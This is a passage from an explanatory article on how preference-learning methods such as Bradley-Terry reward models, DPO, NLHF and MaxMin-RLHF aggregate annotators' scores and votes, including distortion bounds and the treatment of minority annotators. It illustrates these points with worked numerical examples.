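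To see why, suppose two responses have the same average utility. Because the disagreement is symmetric, people who lean towards one response are balanced by people who lean equally strongly towards the other, so the vote splits evenly. If the average utility of one response then rises while the disagreement stays the same, everyone becomes more likely to vote for that response, and it wins a majority. The majority therefore prefers the response with the higher average utility on every pair.

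Economists often model differences in taste with a bell curve, which is symmetric, but the differences in the 70/30 case aren't. The new option has a majority of the votes, so the sign estimator would also rank it above the default. The five-annotator example isn't symmetric either. The gap between Q and P averages 2.2 points, but it is 3.2 points below that average for three annotators and 4.8 points above it for two. A developer who has scores can check for asymmetry, but one who has only a single anonymous vote from each person can't.

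Aouad and colleagues tested the sign estimator on votes from simulated people calibrated to real users, without forcing the disagreement among them to be symmetric. They measured the angle between the learned direction of preference and the true average direction, where 0 degrees is a perfect match and 90 degrees means no relation. Ordinary training was off by 63 degrees and the sign estimator by 41. The sign estimator also reduced disagreement with the population's true average preferences from 12% to 8%. These results are clearly better, but 41 degrees is still a large error. The simulation also defines everyone's utilities in a common unit, so it can't test the assumption that utilities can be compared between people.

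### Why votes can't identify average utility

A better loss function would not completely solve the problem, because different populations can cast identical votes. Suppose the three annotators who prefer P now score P, Q and R at 10, 6 and 1, and the other two score them at 3, 5 and 4. Everyone ranks the responses as before, so the votes don't change. But the means are now 7.2 for P and 5.6 for Q, whereas Q had the higher mean before. A method that uses only the votes must give the same answer in both cases, so in at least one of them it will be wrong about which response has the higher mean. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove in general that, even with unlimited comparisons of this kind, no method can always recover the order of average utilities.

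The new scores also show that the Borda count can pick the wrong winner even when the majority agrees with the means on every pair. P now has a higher mean than Q and beats it by three votes to two, but Q still wins the Borda count by 7 to 6.

Noisy votes contain some information about the strength of preferences, since people with weak preferences vote less consistently, but not enough to determine which response is better on average. Suppose two-thirds of people prefer X to Y with a gap of 1, and one-third prefer Y to X with a gap of 3.23. X gets half the votes, although Y is better on average by about 0.41. If the two responses are swapped, so that most people slightly prefer Y and the rest strongly prefer X, X still gets half the votes but is now better on average.

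This happens because the logistic curve that turns utility gaps into votes flattens as the gap grows, so widening an already large gap adds few votes. If the probability of a vote rose in a straight line with the gap, we could calculate the average gap from the share of votes.

Anonymous votes can still be enough to rank responses by average utility. According to Siththaranjan and colleagues, the fitted rewards give this ranking if people's deviations from the average are independent across responses and follow the same, reasonably ordinary distribution for each. This is plausible when the disagreement is mostly random error, but less so when a prompt has one bland response and one controversial one, because opinions about the controversial response will vary more.

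### How much average utility a voting method can lose

No method can always find the response with the highest average utility, so Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) study how much average utility a method might lose in *Distortion of AI Alignment*. They define a method's distortion as the largest ratio, over all possible populations, of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method delivers. If we divide the five annotators' scores by 10 and treat them as utilities, majority rule picks P and delivers 0.50, while Q would have delivered 0.72. The ratio for these annotators is 1.44.

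Gölz and colleagues assume that all utilities lie between 0 and 1, and that everyone picks A over B with probability σ(η × utility gap), where η is the same for everyone. A larger η means more consistent votes. At η = 5, a person picks a response worth 1 over a response worth 0 about 99.3% of the time. If each person votes only once, the distortion of any method is at least

(η/2) × (1 + e^(−η)) / (1 − e^(−η))

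which is about 2.5 at η = 5. In the worst case, even the best method then delivers only about 40% of the achievable average. When η is small, the bound is close to 1, because a short stretch of the logistic curve is nearly straight.

| Method | Free to move any distance from the reference model | Limited to a set distance from it |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, with one vote per person | At least about η/2 | At least about η/2 |
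| NLHF | About η/2 | About η/2 |
| Bradley-Terry rewards, or DPO | Between about η and a multiple of η² | Can grow exponentially with η, or have no limit |

The entries are for large values of η. In the last row, distortion can be unlimited when the sampling of the two responses in a pair is correlated.

Annotators' mistakes help here because they are more common when a preference is weak, so the votes reflect its strength. If annotators always voted for the response they preferred, the votes would contain no information about strength, and the guarantees would get worse as the number of candidate responses grew. With the example's scores divided by 10 and η = 5, the three annotators who slightly prefer P would vote for it over Q only 62% of the time, while the other two would vote for Q 97% of the time. P would get about 39% of the votes and lose. It would win only if η were above about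 16.

Limiting utilities to the range from 0 to 1 makes the guarantees possible, but it is also an assumption about how people compare. Gölz and colleagues say that it is weaker than the usual normalisations in research on distortion, such as giving everyone the same range, but it still puts the same ceiling on what anyone can gain or lose. With η = 5, no utility gap can be more than five times the one that produces a 73% vote, so the case of 30% who are ten times as strongly opposed can't arise. The ratio also depends on where zero is. Adding 1 to every utility in the example would reduce it from 1.44 to 1.15 without changing any gap or the ranking by total utility.

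The exponential result made standard training look much worse than NLHF. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, 2026), which shares an author, Haghtalab, with the earlier paper, narrowed that conclusion. It analyses standard training with a limit on how extreme the rewards can be, and traces the exponential loss to a mismatch between the responses annotators compare and those the reference model would produce. When the two distributions are the same, distortion grows only in proportion to η, which is the best possible rate. When they differ, it also grows with B, an upper bound on the log ratio of a response's probabilities under the two distributions. The paper's summary for general readers describes the loss as relatively moderate unless the mismatch is extreme.

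A developer can come close to matching the distributions by having annotators compare fresh responses from the model that is about to be trained. If the developer reuses an old dataset of other models' responses, the distributions may not be close. Even when they are, a method with a good rate can still have a large loss, because the lower bound of about η/2 applies to every method.

A method with a better worst case can also make a worse choice in a particular case. When annotators vote exactly as they rank, NLHF picks P in the example, while the Borda count picks Q, which has the higher mean. NLHF's guarantee concerns the average over everyone and, as *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) points out, doesn't extend to groups within the population.

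### Recording who voted

Developers can learn something about disagreement without knowing who cast each vote. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models that output a range of possible rewards for each response instead of one number. They used a dataset from Anthropic in which some votes were about helpfulness and others about harmlessness. Differences between responses explained 89% of the variation in reward for the helpfulness votes and 77% for the harmlessness votes, but only 53% for both together. Developers could tell from this drop that the combined votes followed conflicting standards, even though the training data didn't label which standard each vote followed.

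We can learn much more from votes if we record who cast them. Suppose X and Y each get half the votes. Everyone may be indifferent, or half may prefer X by a gap of 3 while the other half prefer Y by the same gap. We can't distinguish these two populations with one vote per person. If each person votes twice on the same pair, and their mistakes are independent, people in the indifferent population will repeat their answer 50% of the time and people in the divided population 91% of the time.

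Shirali and colleagues use this kind of information to improve DPO. Their method needs two votes from each person and adds a correction for how much people's utility gaps vary, but the correction is only approximate. In the earlier example, where two-thirds prefer X by 1 and one-third prefer Y by 3.23, people who vote twice are as likely to choose X both times as Y both times. With three votes each, 31% choose Y every time and 26% choose X every time, which shows that Y is better on average.

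With more complete data, the average can be learned exactly. Shirali and colleagues divide the population into types of user with similar preferences and suppose that one person of each type votes on every pair. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the odds that everyone votes for Q rather than everyone voting for P are

e^(sum of all the types' utility gaps in favour of Q)

because each type's odds are e raised to its own gap, and multiplying the odds adds the gaps. Suppose there are three equally common types, two of which prefer P by 2 while the third prefers Q by 5. Q gets only 41% of the votes, but unanimous votes favour it by about 2.7 to 1, which correctly shows that its total is higher by 1.

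The drawback is that all three types agree less than 2% of the time. Shirali and colleagues prove that a loss function that trains the policy directly and always finds the right average can't use any of the votes where the types disagree. The alternative is to train a reward model for each type and average the rewards, which uses all of the data but takes more compute and storage. The result also doesn't justify the filter in HelpSteer2-Preference, which could produce unanimous votes by removing all of one type's votes.

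Halpern and colleagues describe other ways to learn how strong people's preferences are. If people's utilities depend on a response's features in a simple enough way, two votes per person on different pairs can identify the whole mix of preferences. Asking people to choose the best of three responses can have a similar effect, and the time someone takes to vote may indicate how close the choice was. Asking people how much they would pay for the response they prefer is more direct.

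Shirali and colleagues also argue that the average is the natural goal for a single policy. They conclude that the rule has to be a weighted sum, since votes don't reveal anyone's offset. They prefer equal weights because unequal ones would need a strong justification. But equal weights have no definite meaning without a common unit, and votes provide one only if everyone is equally noisy.

A developer who records each annotator's votes can at least test that assumption by repeating pairs with an obvious factual answer. This shows how often each annotator makes mistakes when there is little to disagree about. If someone often gets those pairs wrong, their inconsistency on matters of taste may come from carelessness rather than weak preferences.

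## How averaging and voting treat annotators in the minority

Minority annotators are those who rank the responses differently from most others, whether or not they share a demographic group. In the five-annotator example, they are the two who prefer Q, which wins under averaging but loses under majority rule. Averaging doesn't always favour a minority, however. The result depends on how many of them there are, how strongly they feel and how they use the scale.

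### How large a minority must be to prevail

Suppose a share m of the annotators prefers Q to P by G points on average, and everyone else prefers P to Q by g points on average. Q has the higher mean when

m × G > (1 − m) × g

which rearranges to

m > g / (G + g)

Suppose the minority's scores for two responses differ by 7 and the majority's differ by 1 in the other direction. Averaging then favors the minority's preferred response if the minority makes up more than one eighth of the annotators. Two annotators in five would be well above that threshold, but one in ten would lose. Under majority rule between two responses, the threshold is always one half, regardless of how much the scores differ.

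On a scale from 1 to 10, G can be at most 9, so a minority of less than one tenth of the annotators can never outweigh a majority whose members all prefer P by at least one point. This is true even if the majority finds Q only slightly clumsy and the minority finds P useless. In general, a scale with k points limits G to k − 1, so a minority must make up more than 1/k of the annotators to outweigh a majority that prefers P by one point.

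| Scale | Smallest minority that can match a one-point majority |
|---|---|
| Thumbs up or down | 1/2 |
| 0 to 4, as in HelpSteer2 | 1/5 |
| 1 to 10 | 1/10 |
| 1 to 100, as in PRISM | 1/100 |

A finer scale helps a small group only if people with slight preferences report small gaps. If the majority's one-point preference becomes a ten-point preference on the slider, the threshold is still about 9%. A smaller minority can also prevail when many of the others are indifferent. On the ten-point scale, if half of the majority gives P and Q equal scores and the other half scores them one point apart, g is 0.5 and the threshold falls to about 5%. The cap also prevents a single annotator from deciding any comparison by reporting a large enough number.

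The Borda count, which standard training on votes approximates, works like a scale with as many points as there are candidate responses. With K candidates, the minority can rank Q first and P last, K − 1 places apart, while the majority ranks them next to each other. Q then outscores P if the minority makes up more than 1/K of the annotators. With P, Q and R, that threshold is one third, so two annotators in five were enough for Q to win the Borda count, but three in ten would not have been.

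### When averaging protects a minority

Averaging helps most when the same people are repeatedly in the minority. Suppose the same three annotators outvote the same two on every prompt. Majority rule never selects the response the two prefer. Averaging selects it whenever the average gap between their scores for the two responses is more than 1.5 times the majority's, so the two can win on the prompts that matter most to them, while losing on those they care little about.

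This protection works only if people in the minority take part in the annotation and show their feelings in their scores. Suppose 20% of a product's users prefer Q by 7 points and the rest prefer P by 1 point.

| Who scores, and how | Minority's share of annotators | Threshold | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators match the users and score as they feel | 20% | 12.5% | Q |
| The developer recruits half as many from the minority | 10% | 12.5% | P |
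| The minority uses half as much of the scale | 20% | 22.2% | P |
| The majority uses twice as much of the scale | 20% | 22.2% | P |

Each person's feelings are the same in every row. Unequal numbers of labels per person have the same effect as unequal recruitment. Averaging can also give a minority too much influence. Suppose the 20% prefer Q only strongly enough to justify a one-point gap, but habitually score 1 and 10. They then contribute 0.2 × 9 = 1.8 points to the comparison, against the majority's 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, and so overrule four times as many people who feel just as strongly.

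Small panels may also include no minority annotators. If one in ten annotators belongs to the minority, and the developer draws three at random for each response, about 73% of responses get no score from a minority annotator. A reward model trained on many similar responses can still learn from the minority's scores on the other 27%, unless the developer filters out dissenting scores.

Voting removes the effect of how annotators use the rating scale, but not the effect of who was recruited. A minority still loses a vote between two responses, so voting protects majorities from exaggerated scores more than it protects minorities from having their scores misread. When votes are noisy, standard training also gives less weight to people with firm preferences, which further disadvantages a minority that cares strongly.

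### What one reward does to a smaller group

A single model fitted to everyone's votes fits the smaller group worse. *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* (2024) shows that the minority's distance from the pooled preference grows with the majority's share. Suppose 90% of people choose A over B with probability 0.8, and the other 10% choose it with probability 0.2. The pooled probability is 0.74, which is 0.06 from the majority's probability and 0.54 from the minority's. The minority's distance is nine times as large because the majority has nine times as many people.

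Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, proved a similar bound for the fitted reward. The distance between the fitted reward and a group's own reward is at least proportional to ε(1 − η), where ε measures how distinctive the group's preferences are and η is the group's share of the population. They then tested the effect by training one reward model on votes that GPT-4 simulated for two groups of users with different preferences, and varying the ratio of the groups. The last column below weights each group's accuracy by its number of users.

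| Majority to minority | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority | Accuracy over all users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 66.8% | 70.4% | 68.6% |
| 2 to 1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 64.8% |
| 6 to 1 | 72.4% | 45.2% | 68.5% |
| 10 to 1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 68.9% |

When the majority outnumbered the minority ten to one, the reward model picked the minority's preferred response less than half the time. Accuracy over all users was slightly higher than with equal groups, so a developer who checked only that figure would have missed the model's poor accuracy for the minority.

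The trained policies showed the same pattern. In three pairs of groups, GPT-4 judged responses by the minority's preferences, and the policy trained at a ten-to-one ratio beat its starting model only 45% to 46% of the time, so training had left the minority slightly worse off. Each test used 50 prompts, so a five-point shortfall in one test could be chance, but it appeared in all three. Simulated users may also hold more uniform views than real groups do.

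A single reward can also fail every group of users. In *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) describe some users who want detailed answers and others who want concise ones. A Bradley-Terry model that can't tell these users apart treats both kinds of answer as equally good. In their experiments, policies trained on these blended rewards could fail at the task by every group's standard. They also warn that a reward model trained on votes can ignore severe harm to a minority, as in the earlier case where 30% of people strongly opposed an option that 70% mildly preferred. Averaging scores would count that harm, but only up to the limit of the scale.

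Later training can enlarge the majority's advantage. In the earlier DPO example, a 60% majority could raise the probability of its preferred response from 0.3 to about 0.96, so the minority would seldom see its own. Halpern and colleagues report that researchers call this narrowing "preference collapse". Training on averaged scores narrows the policy in the same way, towards whichever response has the higher mean.

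### Rules that give a minority more weight

A developer who wants to protect smaller groups can change the pooling rule. The table shows the results of several rules for the five annotators' scores, first with their original scores and then with the compressed ones, in which the two who prefer Q score P at 5 and Q at 6.

| Rule | Original scores | Compressed scores | What it treats as equal |
|---|---|---|---|
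| Mean over annotators | Q, 7.2 to 5.0 | P, 6.2 to 6.0 | One point from any two people |
| Mean of the two groups' means | Q, 7.5 to 4.5 | Tie, 6.0 to 6.0 | One point in any two groups' averages |
| Lowest score | Q, 6 to 2 | Q, 6 to 5 | The same score from any two people |
| Product of scores | Q, 17,496 to 1,372 | P, 8,575 to 7,776 | The same percentage change for any two people |
| Majority rule | P, 3 to 2 | P, 3 to 2 | One vote from any two people |

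When each group gets equal weight, the groups' sizes don't affect the result. With two groups, the minority wins whenever its average gap is larger than the majority's, even if it is only 1% of the population. Each of its members then counts 99 times as much as each member of the majority. The result also depends on how the developer divides annotators into groups. If the three annotators who prefer P counted as two groups instead of one, P would win 6.33 to 6 on compressed scores instead of tying.

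Demographic categories are a poor guide to the boundaries between groups, since they explained little of how PRISM participants used the scale. Groups based on people's judgments fit the definition of a minority better, but finding them requires many judgments from each person. Giving groups equal weight also helps a minority less when the data are votes rather than scores, because two groups with opposite preferences would tie on every pair, however strongly either felt.

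Taking the lowest score protects whoever is worst off, in groups of any size, but it makes the ranking depend on single annotators. *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (2026) notes that one person with a welfare of 0 reduces both the minimum and the product to 0, whatever everyone else gets. Among hundreds of annotators, almost every response will get the bottom score from somebody, out of strong feeling, carelessness or a wish to block it. The minimum then can't distinguish between responses, so developers who use it usually apply it to groups rather than individual annotators.

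Multiplying the annotators' scores is a less extreme rule. On the compressed scores, moving from Q to P raises three annotators' scores by a sixth and lowers the scores of the other two by a sixth, so the product favors P. On the original scores, the same move cuts those two annotators' scores by more than three quarters. This outweighs the gain to the other three, so the product favors Q.

The compression changes the winner because, after dividing the two annotators' scores by 7, it adds about 4.71 to them while their benchmark stays at 0. Multiplying or dividing the scores by a constant would not have changed the winner on its own. If the benchmark also moved up to 4.71, the two annotators' gains would be 2/7 from P and 9/7 from Q, and Q would win by the same ratio as before. A developer who uses the product without choosing a benchmark is therefore using zero on the scale, which may have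 no particular meaning to the people scoring.

Park and colleagues study a family of rules between the mean and the minimum:

(1/α) × log(average of e^(α × score))

The rule approaches the mean as α approaches 0 and the lowest score as α becomes very negative. On the compressed scores, Q overtakes P once α falls below log(2/3), or about −0.41. Adding the same number to everyone's scores doesn't affect the ranking, but multiplying them can, so a value of α only has meaning for a particular scale. If the developer converts scores to a scale ten times as long and keeps α the same, the rule favours low scorers ten times as strongly.

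An early experiment found little practical difference between these rules. *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (2022) compared people's ratings of statements selected from a set of candidates by the mean, the minimum or the product of a group's scores. None of the rules had the expected advantage on the measure it was meant to maximize. The only clear difference was the opposite of what was expected, since the lowest rating was higher for statements chosen by the mean than for those chosen by the minimum. The statements were meant to win agreement, so people may have disagreed too little for the rules to differ, or the scores may have been too noisy to identify the best candidates.

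### How MaxMin-RLHF applies the minimum to groups

MaxMin-RLHF, the method that Chakraborty and colleagues proposed, finds groups from people's votes and then trains for whichever group is worst off:

1. Start with several reward models, one for each group the developer expects to find.
2. Assign each annotator to the reward model that best predicts that person's votes.
3. Retrain each reward model on the votes of its assigned annotators, and repeat the assignment until it settles. With two simulated groups, every user was in the right group after four rounds.
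4. At each step of policy training, find the group whose expected reward is currently lowest, and update the policy to raise that group's reward.

In a small test with the language model GPT-2, 80% of the simulated preferences were for positive film reviews and 20% were for short ones. Training on a single reward produced positive but long reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were both positive and short. The test was favourable to MaxMin-RLHF because neither group cared about what the other wanted, so a short, positive review suited both.

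In the larger tests, MaxMin-RLHF beat the starting model 56% to 60% of the time by the minority's preferences, compared with 45% to 46% for a single reward trained on ten times as much majority data as minority data. But the paper describes training the MaxMin reward models on an even mix of users, so part of that gap may come from having more minority data. Compared with a single reward trained on equal groups, MaxMin-RLHF's win rate was about 8, 2 and 3 points higher for the minority in the three tests, and slightly higher for the other group.

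Because the method maximises expected rewards, it can mix responses. If the policy gives P with probability p and Q otherwise, the three annotators who prefer P have an expected score of 6 + p, and the other two have 9 − 7p. The lower of these scores is highest at p = 3/8, where both equal 6.375. Compared with always giving Q, this mixture raises the minimum from 6 to 6.375 but lowers the overall mean from 7.2 to 6.375.

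This calculation uses scores, but MaxMin-RLHF learns its rewards from votes, which don't determine each group's offset. Adding 5 to every reward for the group that prefers Q would not change any predicted vote, but it would move the best mixture from 3/8 to always choosing P. Poddar and colleagues point out that votes also determine the size of rewards poorly, so different users' learned rewards can be on very different scales. They address this by training on a bounded measure of how likely a response is to be preferred to others.

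A developer could fix the offsets by setting each group's average reward to zero on the starting model's responses. The method would then help whichever group had gained least from training. That is a reasonable aim, but it still requires a common unit for comparing the groups' gains, and it ignores any disadvantage a group already had under the starting model.

According to Gölz and colleagues, other researchers have since combined clustering with either the same worst-case objective or rules chosen because they satisfy certain axioms. Halpern and colleagues describe a recent alternative that fits a small set of reward models without sorting annotators into groups. The models' combined choices match the observed share of votes on each pair. If 40% of people prefer Q, reward models with 40% of the weight should also prefer Q.

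### One vote per person or two

Rules that protect a minority depend on how people's utilities are spread, as well as on their average. Halpern and colleagues give an example in which one response is worth 2 to everybody, and another is worth 3 to half the population and 1 to the other half. The utilities add up to the same total for both responses, but the product of the utilities of any two people from opposite halves is 4 for the first response and 3 for the second.

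*Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) shows that one vote per person can reveal the average of people's tastes but not how much those tastes vary. The paper models each person's utility for a response as a weighted sum of the response's features, where the weights θ describe that person's tastes. When comparing two responses, the person votes for the first if θ · q is positive, where q is the first response's features minus the second's.

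To learn one person's tastes, a developer could ask about many random comparisons and average the lists q for which the person chose the first response. By symmetry, the result points in the direction of θ. Averaging over people as well gives

average θ = (1/c) × average of (vote × q)

where a vote is 1 or 0 and c depends only on the number of features. The formula never combines two votes from the same person, so many people can each supply one.

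This is consistent with the proof that votes can't always identify average utility, because Ge and colleagues assume that everyone's θ has the same length. Everyone's utility gaps therefore have the same spread over random comparisons, which is close to the assumption behind z-scores. A minority that feels more strongly about everything gets no extra weight, so Ge and colleagues recover an average only by first assuming how different people's utilities compare.

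The spread is harder to learn. Suppose that in one population half the people like formal responses, half dislike them, and nobody cares about length. In another population half like long responses, half like short ones, and nobody cares about formality. Ask two questions:

- Do you prefer a long, slightly formal response or a short, slightly informal one?
- Do you prefer a long, slightly informal response or a short, slightly formal one?

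Two populations can each split evenly between a long and a short response on two questions, yet differ in how individuals choose. In the first population, everyone who picks the long response on one question picks the short one on the other. In the second, half the people pick the long response both times and half pick the short one both times. A developer needs two answers from each person, not just one, to tell whether making responses longer would divide people or leave them indifferent.

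Ge and colleagues prove that two votes per person are enough to recover the whole distribution of tastes, given enough people and a free choice of comparisons. A developer could then combine people's scores by taking their product, or by subtracting a penalty for spread from their mean. But the developer must know which two votes came from the same person, and they note that datasets usually don't keep this information.

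Giving each person one graded vote, which records only whether they strongly prefer a response, also works. If two responses differ mainly in length, nobody in the first population would report a strong preference, while half of the second would strongly prefer the longer response. But this method assumes that everyone has the same threshold for "strongly", so it brings back the problem of comparing people's scales.

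*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes a related argument, by Chidambaram and colleagues, that a choice between two responses can provide too little information when a population contains hidden groups. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) adds that a forced choice may hide indifference. Letting annotators report a tie would help show whether an even split reflects real disagreement.

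Some claims to fairness concern many decisions taken together rather than any single prompt. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) gives the example of two goods that must each go to one of two people. Someone may want each person to get one good, but neither answer to the question of who should get the first good expresses that wish. The paper proves that in such cases no local comparison can reveal an egalitarian priority. Similarly, an annotator might think that a minority should get its preferred tone in 40% of conversations, but votes on individual responses can't record this, so the developer would have to ask about whole policies.

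### Giving people different responses

Much of the conflict between the five annotators exists only because everyone must receive the same response. Ge and colleagues also consider choosing a set of responses and letting each person use their favourite. If the model offers both P and Q, three annotators get a response they score at 7 and two get one they score at 9. The mean rises to 7.8, and nobody is worse off than if everyone received P or everyone received Q.

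Personalisation does this without showing everyone a list. Poddar and colleagues' method uses a few of a user's votes to estimate a set of numbers describing that user's tastes, then predicts rewards that depend on those numbers. They report that it predicted preferences on language tasks 10% to 25% better than earlier methods. *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) continues this approach and explicitly aims to counter the bias towards majority preferences.

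With a personalised model, a developer doesn't have to weigh one user's taste in tone against another's. But the developer still has to make comparisons between people when a response affects someone other than the user, or when annotators disagree about what the model should be allowed to do for anyone. Halpern and colleagues also warn that personalisation can narrow the information people see and reinforce their existing views, and they note calls to limit it.
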